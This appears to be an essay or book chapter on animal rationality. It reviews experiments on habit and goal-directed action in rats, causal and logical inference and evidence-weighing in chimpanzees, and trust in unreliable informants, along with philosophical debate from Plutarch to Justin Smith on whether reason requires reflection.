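In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that practice can make rats insensitive to the value of the food they work for. He let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing a lever and others earn 500, then gave some rats in each group an aversion to the food. In the final test, the aversion reduced pressing among the rats that had earned 100 rewards but made no difference among those that had earned 500. Their pressing had become a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the current value of the result. Like the digger wasp that keeps inspecting her burrow, these rats continued a routine that no longer served its purpose, although the rats had learned their routine.

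In 2011, *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* said that a long series of studies had replicated this effect of extended training. But Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla had already found an exception in 1985. Their rats remained sensitive to the value of their food after extensive training if they had two responses to choose from, each with its own reward. In 2018 Eric Thrailkill and colleagues trained rats to press only while a tone was on. After 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewards, the rats' pressing was still goal-directed. Pressing did become a habit when every tone brought at least one reward, but not when only half of the tones did. The researchers suggest that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing when the result is predictable.

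Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, gave rats one lever at a time, each with a different reward. Some rats could earn a reward about every 15 seconds, and others about every 90 seconds. After 15 sessions, the rats on the fast schedule had earned about 1,400 rewards and pressed from habit, while those on the slow schedule had earned about 470 and were still sensitive to the value of each reward. They then changed the length of the training periods so that the slow schedule provided 1,400 rewards and the fast one 470, and both groups remained goal-directed. A large number of rewards is therefore not enough to produce a habit, at least when they come slowly and the rat alternates between two levers.

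Habits can also be reversed. In another experiment, rats that had practised long enough to form a habit unexpectedly got a different food shortly before the final test. They pressed less if they had an aversion to their usual reward, so they evidently still remembered which food pressing produced.

The evidence that practice has this effect on people is weaker. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press keys for sweets and corn chips, and then eat one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that food, but people who had trained for three days didn't. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extended training. Two other groups also failed to repeat Tricomi's result.

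Some of the volunteers who kept pressing may not have been acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that a volunteer who is full may still want to earn some sweets for later. They used money instead of food and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day did. Most of the students pressed less for the reward that now cost them money, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Researchers who study rats can avoid part of this problem by offering the animals the food afterwards to check that they refuse it.

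Adams's result is therefore a genuine one for rats under some conditions, but no fixed amount of practice turns an action into a habit.

### Belief and desire in a rat

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out two criteria for calling an animal's act intentional. The belief criterion requires the act to depend on what the animal has learned about whether it causes a result. The desire criterion requires the act to depend on how much the animal now wants that result. If an animal meets both, we can explain its act by saying that it wanted something and believed the act would bring it.

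Researchers use the devaluation test to check for desire. To check for belief, they can change the connection between the act and the result. For example, they can start giving a rat food just as often when it doesn't press as when it does. A rat that presses in order to get food should then press less, even though it is still hungry and the food hasn't changed. Rats do press less, unless pressing has become a habit.

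An act can look purposeful without meeting the belief criterion. Wayne Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a runway where a food bowl retreated twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them if they walked away, so they could only reach the food that way. The chicks kept running after the bowl and did not learn to walk away. They apparently ran towards food whatever the result, though running to food seems to be a clear example of acting on a belief and a desire.

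However, failing a test like this doesn't prove that an animal has no reasons. Someone steering a small boat for the first time may push the tiller left because she wants to turn left, although this turns the boat right. She has a reason but is mistaken about the result. Perhaps the chicks also had a mistaken belief, but one they couldn't correct. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that an animal acts for reasons than failing it is evidence that the animal doesn't.

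Heyes and Dickinson's criteria exclude a rat with a strong habit, even though its behaviour is learned. A rat can meet the criteria without thinking about its beliefs, by changing what it does when the facts or its wants change.

### Dretske and the bird that avoids butterflies

The philosopher Fred Dretske drew the line elsewhere, between learning and instinct. In *Minimal Rationality* (2006), he asked what it takes for an animal to act for its own reasons, good or bad. In one of his examples, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. The next day, it sees a viceroy, a harmless butterfly that looks much like a monarch, and leaves it alone.

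A state in the bird's brain registers the butterfly's appearance. It acquired its tendency to make the bird keep away because, in the bird's own experience, butterflies that looked like this were followed by sickness. What the state means to the bird therefore helps to explain why the bird avoids the viceroy. The bird is mistaken about the viceroy but has a reason for avoiding it, and Dretske calls such behaviour minimally rational.

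Many moths can hear bats' calls. They turn away from a faint call, which usually comes from a distant bat, but dive or fly erratically when the call is loud. The state of the moth's nerves means that a bat is near, but it came to control this moth's flight because moths with this wiring escaped more often and left more young, not because of what it means. On Dretske's view, evolution explains the dive, and the moth has no reason of its own for diving.

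The moth's response is innate but sensitive to circumstances, since it depends on how close the bat seems to be. Dretske can accept this, because a thermostat is sensitive to circumstances too. Scrub jays are a harder case for him, because their innate urge to hide food varies with their appetite. Dretske would presumably say that a jay has its own reason to stop hiding worms after finding them spoiled, but no reason of its own for hiding food in the first place. This division is reasonable, but it treats what the animal wants now as less important than where its behaviour came from.

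Suppose a second bird hatches with a brain exactly like that of the bird that fell ill, because its genes happened to produce the same connections. It has never eaten a monarch, but it avoids them in the same way and would learn just as quickly to eat them if they turned out to be harmless. Dretske has to say that only the first bird has a reason for avoiding viceroys. Papineau and Heyes, in *Rational or associative?*, are not convinced that an animal would be any less rational if the same structure came from natural selection rather than learning.

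Having a reason doesn't seem to depend on history in the way that being a real banknote does. A perfect forgery may be physically identical to a real note, but it isn't money, because of where it came from. History does matter to some things, then, so Dretske's view is not absurd. But the two birds would respond in the same way to any new evidence and any change in their wants, so we could predict and explain what they do next in the same terms. The first bird's history explains how it got its reason, and the second bird's genes could explain how it got the same one.

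Habits cause the opposite problem for Dretske. A rat that has earned 500 rewards learned to press because pressing brought it food, so his account seems to count its pressing as done for a reason. But when the rat presses for food it would refuse to eat, it is odd to say it is pressing to get the food. His account includes this habit, even though the pressing doesn't depend on what the rat wants, and excludes all innate behaviour, even when that behaviour closely follows what the animal wants.

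### Hearing a tone and causing one

Rats that pass the devaluation test combine two facts about the same food. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats could make a harder inference, about causes. Blaisdell gives the example of a woman who has hung her washing outside and notices that a window is wet. She might conclude that it has rained and worry about her washing. But if she has just splashed the window while watering the garden, the wet window is no reason for her to think it has rained.

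In the experiment, a light came on for ten seconds, followed by either a tone or some sugar solution. If the rats understood the light as a cause of both, they should have expected sugar when they heard the tone, because the light had probably come on. The researchers then put a new lever in the box. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone, while for others the tone came on regardless of what they did. Rats that produced the tone looked for sugar less often than rats that only heard it, as if they realised that the light had not caused the tone.

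The researchers also trained the rats with a noise that came on with sugar. If the noise caused sugar, it should not matter whether the rat or the apparatus produced it. As the researchers expected, this made less difference with the noise than with the tone. A simple association between the tone and sugar would not explain this pattern, because it should have made the rats look for sugar after any tone, whether or not they had produced it.

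Dominic Dwyer, John Starns and Robert Honey (2009) proposed a more mundane explanation, that a rat busy with a lever has less time to put its nose in the food tray. When they repeated the experiment, rats again spent less time at the tray if they had produced the sound themselves. But the difference was at least as large for the noise as for the tone, which the causal explanation does not predict. They also found that rats that pressed the lever more while the sounds were on visited the tray less.

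The competition between pressing and looking for food might still have hidden causal reasoning. Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012) therefore tried to reduce the competition, for example by removing the lever as soon as the rat pressed it. They still didn't find Blaisdell's pattern. In one experiment, the rats looked for sugar more often when they had caused the tone than when they had merely heard it, the opposite of what we'd expect if they were reasoning causally.

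The laboratories' methods differed in some ways, so these failures don't prove that Blaisdell's rats were merely busy. Blaisdell also reports further experiments that found the original effect. But a result that depends this much on the laboratory is weak evidence that rats in general reason about causes. The devaluation test is much better evidence that rats use what they know about the results of their own actions.

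Researchers also disagree about what would count as causal reasoning. In a 2013 experiment by Cody Polack and colleagues, rats learned to press a lever for water and then learned that pressing also produced a tone. Later, with no lever present, the tone came before an electric shock. When they got the lever back, these rats pressed it less than rats that had not received the tone and shock together. Blaisdell calls this perhaps the best direct evidence that an animal has formed an idea of cause and effect. Savanah cites the same study to support the view that associations explain causal learning.

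### Whether an association can be a reason

The philosopher Papineau and the psychologist Heyes think this kind of dispute rests on a false choice. They illustrate it with an experiment on Japanese quail by Chana Akins and Thomas Zentall (1998). Each quail watched another work a lever with either its beak or its foot. Those watching tended to copy the other bird's method if that bird got food, but not if it got nothing.

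Conditioning might explain what the watching quail did, even though they had neither pressed the lever nor eaten anything. Quail are sociable and often eat together, so the sight of another bird eating may itself have become rewarding. If quail also tend to copy one another, that reward could strengthen the watching bird's urge to peck without it expecting any food or working out how to get it.

Papineau and Heyes suggest a devaluation test to find out. Quail could watch one method produce red food and the other green food, and then eat their fill of the red. A bird with only a strengthened urge should still use either method, while one that expects a particular food should avoid the method that produces red. But they point out that this avoidance would also have an associative explanation. The bird might have associated each method with its food, so that losing its appetite for red food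 makes it less likely to use the method that leads to it.

The same explanation could apply to Adams and Dickinson's rats, but they could still have had reasons for pressing the lever. A rat that has associated pressing with food has the information that pressing brings food. This information combines with the sight of the lever and the rat's hunger to make it press, much as a belief combines with a desire. The process can be both associative and rational, because "associative" describes how the rat acquires and stores the information, and "rational" describes how well its behavior fits what it knows and wants.

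Dickinson's views have moved in this direction. In 1985 he argued that rats must store their knowledge of what pressing does in a form resembling a sentence, so that they can reason with it. By 2012 he was arguing that a rat's capacity for practical reasoning emerges from associative processes.

Papineau and Heyes also reject the idea that a rational animal is one that can draw any inference from what it knows, because no real brain can do this. They would rather ask which inferences a particular animal can draw. This is good advice, but some associations are still better candidates for reasons than others. A habit and a goal-directed action may both depend on associations, yet only the goal-directed action changes when the animal stops wanting the result.

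Suppose a rat has never pressed a lever, but has often seen one sink by itself just before food arrives. Simple conditioning could teach the rat to expect food whenever the lever sinks. On its own, it would not lead the rat to press the lever when hungry, because the rat has never got food by pressing it. A person who had watched the same thing would probably try pressing the lever.

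## Apes that infer where food is and weigh the evidence

The rats that stopped pressing a lever for food that had made them ill were combining two things they had learned separately. A dog in an old story from the Greek philosopher Chrysippus seems to do something closer to logic. She chases a rabbit to a place where the road divides into three paths, sniffs the first two and finds no scent, then runs down the third without sniffing it (Engelmann, Haux and colleagues, 2023, *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*).

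If there were only two paths, A and B, we could write her reasoning like this:

A or B

Not A

So B

Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism, and psychologists often call it inference by exclusion. With three paths, the dog has to rule out two. Chrysippus eventually decided the dog was doing something simpler. Many people still agree with him, partly because "or" and "not" are words and a dog has no language.

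### Two cups

In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call gave great apes a version of the dog's problem. He hid food in one of two cups, then either showed the apes the inside of one cup or shook it. Many of the apes that learned one cup was empty went straight to the other. Engelmann and colleagues report that chimpanzees that saw inside the empty cup did this in nearly every trial, both in 2004 and when Call repeated the test in 2006.

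An ape could pass this test just by avoiding the empty cup. Animals that find nothing in one place often try somewhere else, and here only one other place was available. But avoiding an empty container doesn't explain the results of an earlier test by David and Ann Premack, described in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2019). Each chimpanzee watched an experimenter put two equally attractive foods in separate containers. The experimenter secretly took one food out and then, for example, ate it in front of the chimpanzee. Some chimpanzees chose the container that still held food, although they had not seen an empty one.

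Call later tested the same explanation more directly. Jones and Call (2025) describe the experiment in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*. Call hid food in one of a pair of cups behind a barrier, while a third cup stood untouched on the table. He then showed the apes what was in one of the pair, removed that cup, and let them choose between its partner and the third cup. They preferred the partner if the removed cup had been empty, but had no preference if it had held the food. Apes that were only avoiding an empty cup would have had no reason to prefer the partner in either case.

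Another explanation is harder to rule out. An ape might think that each cup may hold food, eliminate the empty one and try the other because it may hold food, without realising that it must. Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggested an even simpler explanation in 2020, that apes and young children guess where the food is and treat the guess as a fact. If the guess was wrong, they would guess again, so they would never have to consider two possibilities at once.

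### Probabilities without logic

The philosopher Michael Rescorla proposed another alternative in 2009. Melis and Monsó explain that, on his account, the animal has something like a map with a probability for each place, and updates the probabilities as it gets new information.

Suppose Chrysippus's dog misses the scent one time in ten when a rabbit has gone down a path, and never smells a rabbit where there wasn't one. At first, the rabbit is equally likely to have taken path A, B or C. After she finds no scent on A or B, the probabilities of the three paths are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.1 to 1, so the probability of C is 1/(0.1 + 0.1 + 1), or about 83%. She runs down C without sniffing again, because stopping would let the rabbit get further away. She has not used "or" or "not", and she is fairly confident rather than certain.

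Rescorla explains the dog's behavior without logic, but the dog may still be reasoning, because she combines several pieces of information to reach a conclusion that they support. As with the desert ant's route home, though, the dog's brain might do the calculation without the dog inferring anything.

Another philosopher, José Luis Bermúdez, suggested that an ape may represent food as present in one cup or absent from the other, and be disposed to expect it in one when it doesn't find it in the other. Tyler Burge objected that this account needs a new pair of opposites for every subject, whereas apes exclude possibilities about causes as well as places. Melis and Monsó similarly object that Rescorla's principles apply only to particular kinds of map. This objection seems less damaging to Rescorla, since probabilities can describe causes too.

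Apes' inferences may not be very general. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* reports tests of whether apes could work out if a partly hidden breadstick was broken. In the first experiment, only one of the 12 apes seemed able to, and a simpler strategy could explain even that success. The others may have needed more experience with breadsticks.

### Three and four cups

Tests with more cups can distinguish between some of these explanations. In the three-cup test, the experimenter puts one piece of food in cup A and another in either B or C. An ape that recognises that food is certain to be in A but only possibly in B or C should choose A. An ape that makes one guess for each piece of food will guess, say, B for the second piece, and will then have no reason to prefer A to B.

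In the four-cup test, there is one piece of food in cup A or B and another in C or D. The experimenter then shows that A is empty. The food from that pair must be in B, while C and D each have an even chance of holding the other piece. These are the shares of trials in which we should expect an ape to choose the cup that certainly holds food:

| How the ape chooses | Three cups | Four cups, one shown to be empty |
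|---|---|---|
| Treats all the remaining cups alike | 33% | 33% |
| Makes one guess for each piece of food | 50% | 50% |
| Works out which cup is certain and prefers it | 100% | 100% |

Engelmann and colleagues gave both tests to 16 chimpanzees in Uganda. Jones and Call report that the chimpanzees chose the certain cup in 51% of the three-cup trials, and in 48% of the four-cup trials in which they had seen an empty cup. Both rates are very close to what Leahy and Carey's account predicts. Three-year-olds choose the certain cup in the four-cup test more often than chance, but younger children don't.

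These results don't help us choose between logic and Rescorla's probabilities. An ape that updated its probabilities correctly would give B a probability of 100% and C and D 50% each, so it would choose B, as would an ape that used logic. If the chimpanzees' results count against logic, they count equally against accurate updating.

In another version of the four-cup test, the experimenter opens a cup that contains food and throws the food away. The other cup in that pair must be empty, so the ape should switch to the other pair. An ape choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch two thirds of the time. The chimpanzees switched in 85% of trials. Children don't reliably switch until they are five. However, a chimpanzee could succeed by remembering that one piece of food went into that pair and is now gone. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that explanations without deductive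 logic fitted their results best overall.

In a 2021 study by Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues, three olive baboons passed the version of the four-cup test in which they saw an empty cup, but they performed exactly at chance when they had found food first. Jones and Call tested 19 apes of four species at an English zoo. As a group, the apes switched pairs more often after seeing food than after seeing an empty cup, and there was no sign that they had learned to do so during the test. But this pattern alone could come from a simple rule of staying with a pair after seeing an empty cup and leaving it after seeing a full one. The six chimpanzees in the group didn't adjust their choices at all. They were older than most of the other apes, and the researchers tested them in a shared area where other apes could distract them.

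The same two researchers had already found a way to test chimpanzees with only two cups. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees chose a cup and could then exchange it for a smaller but certain reward. They accepted the exchange more often when they had not seen where the food went, which suggests that they did not treat a guess as a fact.

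In another part of the study, the chimpanzees chose one of two cups, saw inside the other, and then decided whether to exchange their own cup for half a piece of food. Before they saw inside the other cup, theirs had an even chance of holding a whole piece, so it was worth half a piece on average. If the other cup was empty, theirs had to hold the food, and if the other cup held the food, theirs had to be empty. They took the half piece more often when the other cup held the food. A chimpanzee that was only avoiding a cup it had seen to be empty would not do this, because it never saw inside its own. The chimpanzees must have linked the contents of the two cups, through logic, probability or knowledge that there was only one piece of food.

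### Changing an answer when the clue is better

An ape may be able to revise its beliefs even if it can't reason with "or". Melis and Monsó point out that someone who thinks food is in a box, looks inside and changes their mind has to represent two incompatible situations, but only one at a time. At about age two, children can deny that something is true, well before they master the disjunctive syllogism. So the chimpanzees' poor results with three and four cups don't show that they can't respond rationally to evidence.

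Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested how chimpanzees weigh evidence at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda. They hid food in one of two boxes, gave the chimpanzees a clue and let them choose a box. The chimpanzees then got a clue favouring the other box and chose again. Seeing food through a window was the strongest clue, hearing it rattle was weaker, and seeing crumbs was the weakest. A rattle could therefore be the weaker clue in one comparison and the stronger in another.

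The researchers compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. As a simple illustration, suppose that seeing food in a box multiplies the odds in favour of that box by 9, and hearing a rattle from it multiplies them by 3. If a chimpanzee sees food in box 1, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of that box. A rattle from box 2 reduces them to 3 to 1, so the chimpanzee should stay with box 1. If it hears the rattle first, it should choose box 2, then switch to box 1 when it sees the food.

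The chimpanzees behaved much like this. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a conference talk about the research, reports that the first two experiments involved 15 animals. In both, the animals changed their choice more often when the first clue was weak, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, reports that the chimpanzees followed the evidence about 80% of the time across all five experiments.

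This shows that the chimpanzees weren't just keeping to their first choice or following the latest clue, which would have made them change their minds in either order. It doesn't show that they thought about their evidence. They might simply have been more attracted to visible food than to a rattle, and more to a rattle than to crumbs. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko he thought many other animals would pass this test. The team therefore added three more experiments.

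In the third experiment, one box had a strong clue in its favour, one had a weak clue and a third had none. The researchers took away the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzees could choose. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* reports that the chimpanzees then consistently preferred the box with the weak clue. This counts against the idea that they had noticed only the strongest clue. But they need not have kept both possibilities in mind from the start. A chimpanzee could have settled on the best box and, after the researchers removed it, made a new guess based on the weak clue it remembered.

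The fourth experiment tested whether chimpanzees just count clues. After hearing one box rattle, they heard either the same rattle again or the sound of another piece of food dropping into that box. ScienceAlert explains that the repeated rattle gave them no new information. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch to that box after the new sound, so they weren't simply adding up noises. But they may not have recognised that the second rattle was redundant. Many animals lose some interest in a repeated sound, and another piece of food would also mean a bigger reward if they chose correctly.

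### A rattle, a stone and a leaf

The fifth experiment matters most to the dispute about reflection. In Krywko's description, a chimpanzee hears something rattle in box 1 and sees a trail of peanuts leading to box 2. It chooses box 1, since a rattle is the better clue. The researcher then takes a stone out of box 1 and lets the chimpanzee choose again.

The stone is an undermining defeater, which is information that a reason for a belief is unreliable. Because of the stone, the rattle is no longer a good reason to think there is food in box 1. There could still be food in the box, since it can hold both a stone and a piece of apple. If the researcher had opened the box and shown that it was empty, that would have been evidence that the belief was false, which philosophers call an overriding defeater.

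Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either box, and a box with food in it always rattles. A box without food rattles one time in ten, when it contains something else hard. The rattle from box 1 then favours that box by 10 to 1. Suppose also that the trail of peanuts is three times as likely to lead to the box with the food as to the other box. The trail leads to box 2, so the two clues together favour box 1 by 10 to 3, a probability of about 77%.

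Once the stone comes out, the rattle is just as likely whether or not there is food in box 1, because the stone would have made a noise anyway. The rattle therefore multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 10. The only remaining evidence is the peanuts, which favour box 2 by 3 to 1, so the probability that the food is in box 1 falls to 25%. If a leaf came out instead, the probability would stay at 77%, because a leaf doesn't rattle and something else in the box must have made the noise.

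*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports this comparison in tests of 22 chimpanzees. After the rattle, the researcher revealed either a stone or a leaf. In another version, the chimpanzees saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the researcher then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen with no picture. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen. The difference was about the same for sight and sound, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

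The chimpanzees' response to the leaf rules out several simpler strategies. They weren't changing boxes every time the researcher took something out, every time that thing wasn't food, or just because they had another chance to choose. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not part of the team, told Live Science that this experiment showed a kind of rationality that the first two did not. To respond differently to a stone and a leaf, a chimpanzee had to remember what had led it to choose the box and connect this with what it saw now.

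### From discounting a clue to assessing it

Melis and Monsó had argued two years earlier that this sort of behaviour could show reflective responsiveness to reasons. They follow Christine Korsgaard's account, on which reflecting on evidence involves identifying it as evidence and assessing it in thought. People usually show they can do this by saying why they believe something when asked. For example, a man who expects a rail strike to be called off may say he heard on the radio that the employers had accepted the workers' demands.

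However, someone can also show it by responding to an undermining defeater. If she learns that a source is unreliable, she should distrust what it indicates next. Melis and Monsó argue that to do this she has to identify information as evidence and judge that it is likely to be misleading. These are the two things Korsgaard requires. A gazelle that runs from a rustle in the bushes only has to determine whether a predator is nearby. Someone who distrusts a source also responds to information about how good her evidence is.

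This view requires thoughts about evidence, but not thoughts about one's own thoughts, so Melis and Monsó think an animal might meet the requirement without language. If they are right, and if the chimpanzees treated the stone as a reason to distrust the rattle, chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. Schleihauf and colleagues also draw this conclusion, saying that the animals represent pieces of evidence explicitly, weigh them and evaluate conflicts between them.

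However, a chimpanzee could discount the rattle by thinking only about the box. It might first think that food made the noise, then see the stone and realise that the stone made it. It would then have no particular reason to expect food in that box, and there were peanuts beside the other one. This inference is quite sophisticated, because the chimpanzee has to find a new cause for something it heard earlier, but it doesn't require any idea of evidence, or of a clue being good or bad.

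In the calculation with odds, too, nothing represented the rattle as misleading evidence. Its value fell from 10 to 1 because the stone explained the noise. Rescorla's explanation of Chrysippus's dog can therefore be extended to the chimpanzees, as long as their map includes causes as well as places. The same applies to the apple picture, if the chimpanzee realises that what it saw through the glass was a picture.

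Melis and Blakey (2025) defend the link between defeaters and reflection, but a distinction they draw in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* supports this objection. They discuss a puzzle about what place you are in after you overtake the runner in second place. Many people immediately answer "first". Someone who thinks more carefully will realise the answer is "second", but she can do so without asking whether her evidence supports it. Melis and Blakey say that people can make sophisticated inferences without considering whether their premises support their conclusion. If so, a chimpanzee could work out where the rattle came from without considering whether the rattle was good evidence.

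Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that Engelmann thinks it is hard to find an explanation that doesn't involve reflection. He could reply that, in a case like this, assessing a clue just means realising what really made the noise. A woman who hears a creak upstairs, fears a burglar and then sees the cat come down might think only "it was the cat". We would normally say she had realised the noise was no reason to be afraid, even if she never put it to herself that way.

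This reply is reasonable, but if someone asked, the woman could also say that the creak had been her only evidence of a burglar. Her thought about the cat counts as an assessment partly because of what else she could do with it. We don't know that a chimpanzee can do anything comparable. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds, thinks the results suggest a capacity for reflection, but he told Scientific American that he was undecided about the form it takes. He also thought that chimpanzees might think mainly in pictures. A picture of a stone rattling in a box would be enough for the inference about causes, but it is harder to see how a picture could represent the rattle as poor evidence.

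The fifth experiment strongly supports the claim that chimpanzees can reconsider what caused an earlier clue, which is more than the jays did when they learned that crickets go bad. It gives weaker support to the claim that chimpanzees assess clues as evidence. To show that, researchers need a case in which a clue becomes less trustworthy but no single object explains why.

### Grapes behind lenses and unreliable informants

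Some earlier experiments come closer to this. Carla Krachun and colleagues (2016) let chimpanzees choose between a large grape that looked small through one lens and a small grape that looked large through another. Every chimpanzee passed. The chimpanzees could have learned to choose whichever grape looked smaller, but Melis and Monsó think this is unlikely, because chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such a rule. They suggest instead that the chimpanzees understood that the large grape only looked small, and so treated its appearance as a misleading sign of its size.

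An animal can also correct for a distortion without thinking about it, as desert ants correct for the slope of a hill. The chimpanzees did worse in a similar test where mirrors made it look as if there were more grapes in a group. They may have lost interest because the test took longer to set up, or their understanding of appearances may have been limited to certain cases.

A person who gives false information provides a better test, because she can mislead in several ways. An animal that has followed her signal and found nothing may gradually lose interest in that signal. But if it distrusts the person herself, it should also be wary the first time she uses a new signal.

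Vervet monkeys seem to do something like weighing evidence. In 1988 Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's "wrr" call, which normally means that another group is nearby, when there was no other group. The listeners came to ignore it but still responded to the same call from other monkeys. They also paid less attention to that monkey's "chutter", a different call with a similar meaning, and soon dismissed it. But they did not ignore the chutter from the start, and because the calls' meanings are so similar, their loss of interest in one might have spread to the other.

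Dogs can distinguish between informants as well. Akiko Takaoka and colleagues (2015) found that dogs tended to stop following a person's cues about where food was after she had misled them. They followed a new person's cues, so they weren't just tired of the experiment. Still, the dogs could have learned to associate the first person's cues with finding no food.

In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder, Melis and colleagues (2025) designed a test to avoid this problem and gave it to 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated which of two screens had a reward behind it, and another indicated the right screen only half the time. Each used three different actions, such as crouching by a screen or making a sound there. The researchers expected the children and animals to be less willing to follow the unreliable person when she began using a new action.

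The children, dogs and pigs were about as willing to follow the unreliable person as the reliable one. They followed both less often in later trials, which could mean they had become generally uncertain.

The test may have given the dogs too little reason to distrust the informant. She was right half the time about two screens, so a dog that followed her found the reward as often as a dog that ignored her. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* suggests that even adults' responses in this kind of task depend on how strong the evidence against an informant is. An informant who was usually wrong would give animals a better reason to distrust her. But the animals could then succeed by learning to go to the opposite screen, so the researchers would still have to look at how the animals responded when she first used a new action.

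We don't know how chimpanzees would do in this test. If one person's rattles misled a chimpanzee, and it then distrusted her the first time she pointed but trusted someone else who pointed, no stone or picture would explain the difference. The simplest explanation would be that the chimpanzee thought of her as an unreliable source.

### What another chimpanzee has seen

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* also reports a newer experiment with 22 chimpanzees, in which each animal chose a box and then watched a competitor choose the other one. Sometimes the chimpanzee had evidence for its own choice, and sometimes it could see that the competitor had evidence, but not what it was. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round.

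If chimpanzees can judge how well informed another chimpanzee is, their ability to assess evidence may not be tied to one noise or one object. But this result is less convincing than the one with the stone. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 23. The comparison also changes both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's, and a chimpanzee with no evidence of its own might be more willing to change its mind whatever the competitor had seen. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how often chimpanzees without evidence followed a competitor that was also guessing.

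Hanna Schleihauf, who led the 2025 study, thinks people differ from chimpanzees partly because people give and ask for reasons. A chimpanzee can notice that its competitor has looked into a box, but a person in the same position could ask the competitor what was in it and whether they got a good look.

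## Does rationality require reflection?

The chimpanzees that changed boxes when a stone came out may have judged that the rattle was poor evidence, or they may only have realised that the stone had made the noise. If rationality requires reflection, the difference matters a great deal. Philosophers have defended three views: that reason needs no deliberation, that only creatures capable of reflection are rational, and that rationality comes in degrees or covers only some parts of a creature's life.

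### Plutarch's pig and Rorario's dog

In Plutarch's *Bruta animalia ratione uti*, a comic dialogue about 1,900 years old, Odysseus tries to persuade Gryllus, a Greek whom the witch Circe has turned into a pig, to become human again. Gryllus would rather stay a pig. He gets Odysseus to agree that land which bears crops by itself is better than rocky Ithaca, which yields little however hard people work it. A soul that produces virtue without lessons, he argues, is likewise better than one that needs them. Gryllus adds that no person taught sick pigs to look for crabs in the river, or wounded goats to eat the herb dittany. If nature taught them, he says, they had the wisest of teachers, and anyone who won't call their skill reason should find a more honourable name for it.

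The remedies sound like folklore, and we can't be sure how seriously Plutarch meant any of this. The comparison with land is also awkward for Gryllus, because soil can produce plenty of wheat without having reasons. And he can make his case only because Circe has given him the power to argue.

Des Chene (2006), in *‘Animal’ as category*, tells how a cardinal entertained his dinner guests, among them the sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Girolamo Rorario, with a dog that sang from a book of music. When Rorario remarked that reason rules most powerfully in people, the cardinal asked whether animals didn't have it too. Rorario replied that he had long wondered about this, and he later wrote a treatise arguing that animals often use reason better than people do. According to Muratori (2015), in *Between Machinery and Rationality*, he probably wrote it in 1539, but it was not printed until 1648.

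The philosopher Justin E. H. Smith wanted to write a new version of Rorario's book. He told New Humanist that he couldn't interest a publisher, so the idea became part of his book *Irrationality* (2019). In the same year, he published an essay in Aeon called *If reason exists without deliberation, it cannot be uniquely human*. Its main argument is roughly this:

1. Reason is the power to do the right thing in the right circumstances.
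2. Animals often do the right thing without deliberating, simply because of the kind of creature they are.
3. So reason does not require deliberation, and people are not the only creatures that have it.

Smith offers the first premise only as a suggestion. He also credits Rorario with the idea that hesitation is a weakness. On this view, people survey their options because they don't yet know what to do, whereas animals act straight away. In *The No-brainer Problem* (2019), an extract from his book, Smith considers the American habit of calling an easy decision a "no-brainer". The phrase implies that someone could make the right choice without a brain, and he suggests that choosing this way might be the ultimate expression of reason.

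Hesitation is a weakness in some situations but not in others. A woman who sees a toddler step off the kerb should grab him without considering her options, but if she is choosing between two treatments for a serious illness, she should compare them. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor makes a similar point in Mind Matters' *An Atheist Argues Against Reason* (2019), a hostile reply to Smith. He argues that stopping to reason about a pouncing lion would be fatal, but that reasoning about why mould had killed some bacteria led to penicillin.

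Some animals hesitate as well. In the 1930s, psychologists noticed that a rat at a fork in a maze often stops and looks both ways before choosing. Rats tend to do this less once they know the maze well. So even if hesitation is a sign of ignorance, it is not unique to people.

### Planets and mistakes

Egnor also objects that doing the right thing may be a mere reflex. A man who touches a hot stove jerks his hand away before he feels any pain, and would do so whatever he believed about stoves. On Smith's definition, this seems to count as reason. Egnor thinks reason is an immaterial power of abstract thought that only people have. That view is much harder to defend than his objection, which doesn't depend on it.

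The definition also covers plants, such as the peas that grow more root in the better pot. Smith accepts this. Planets do not deliberate about their orbits either, and he suggests that the laws they follow may be part of a rational order that runs through all of nature. He notes that many ancient philosophers saw the world this way.

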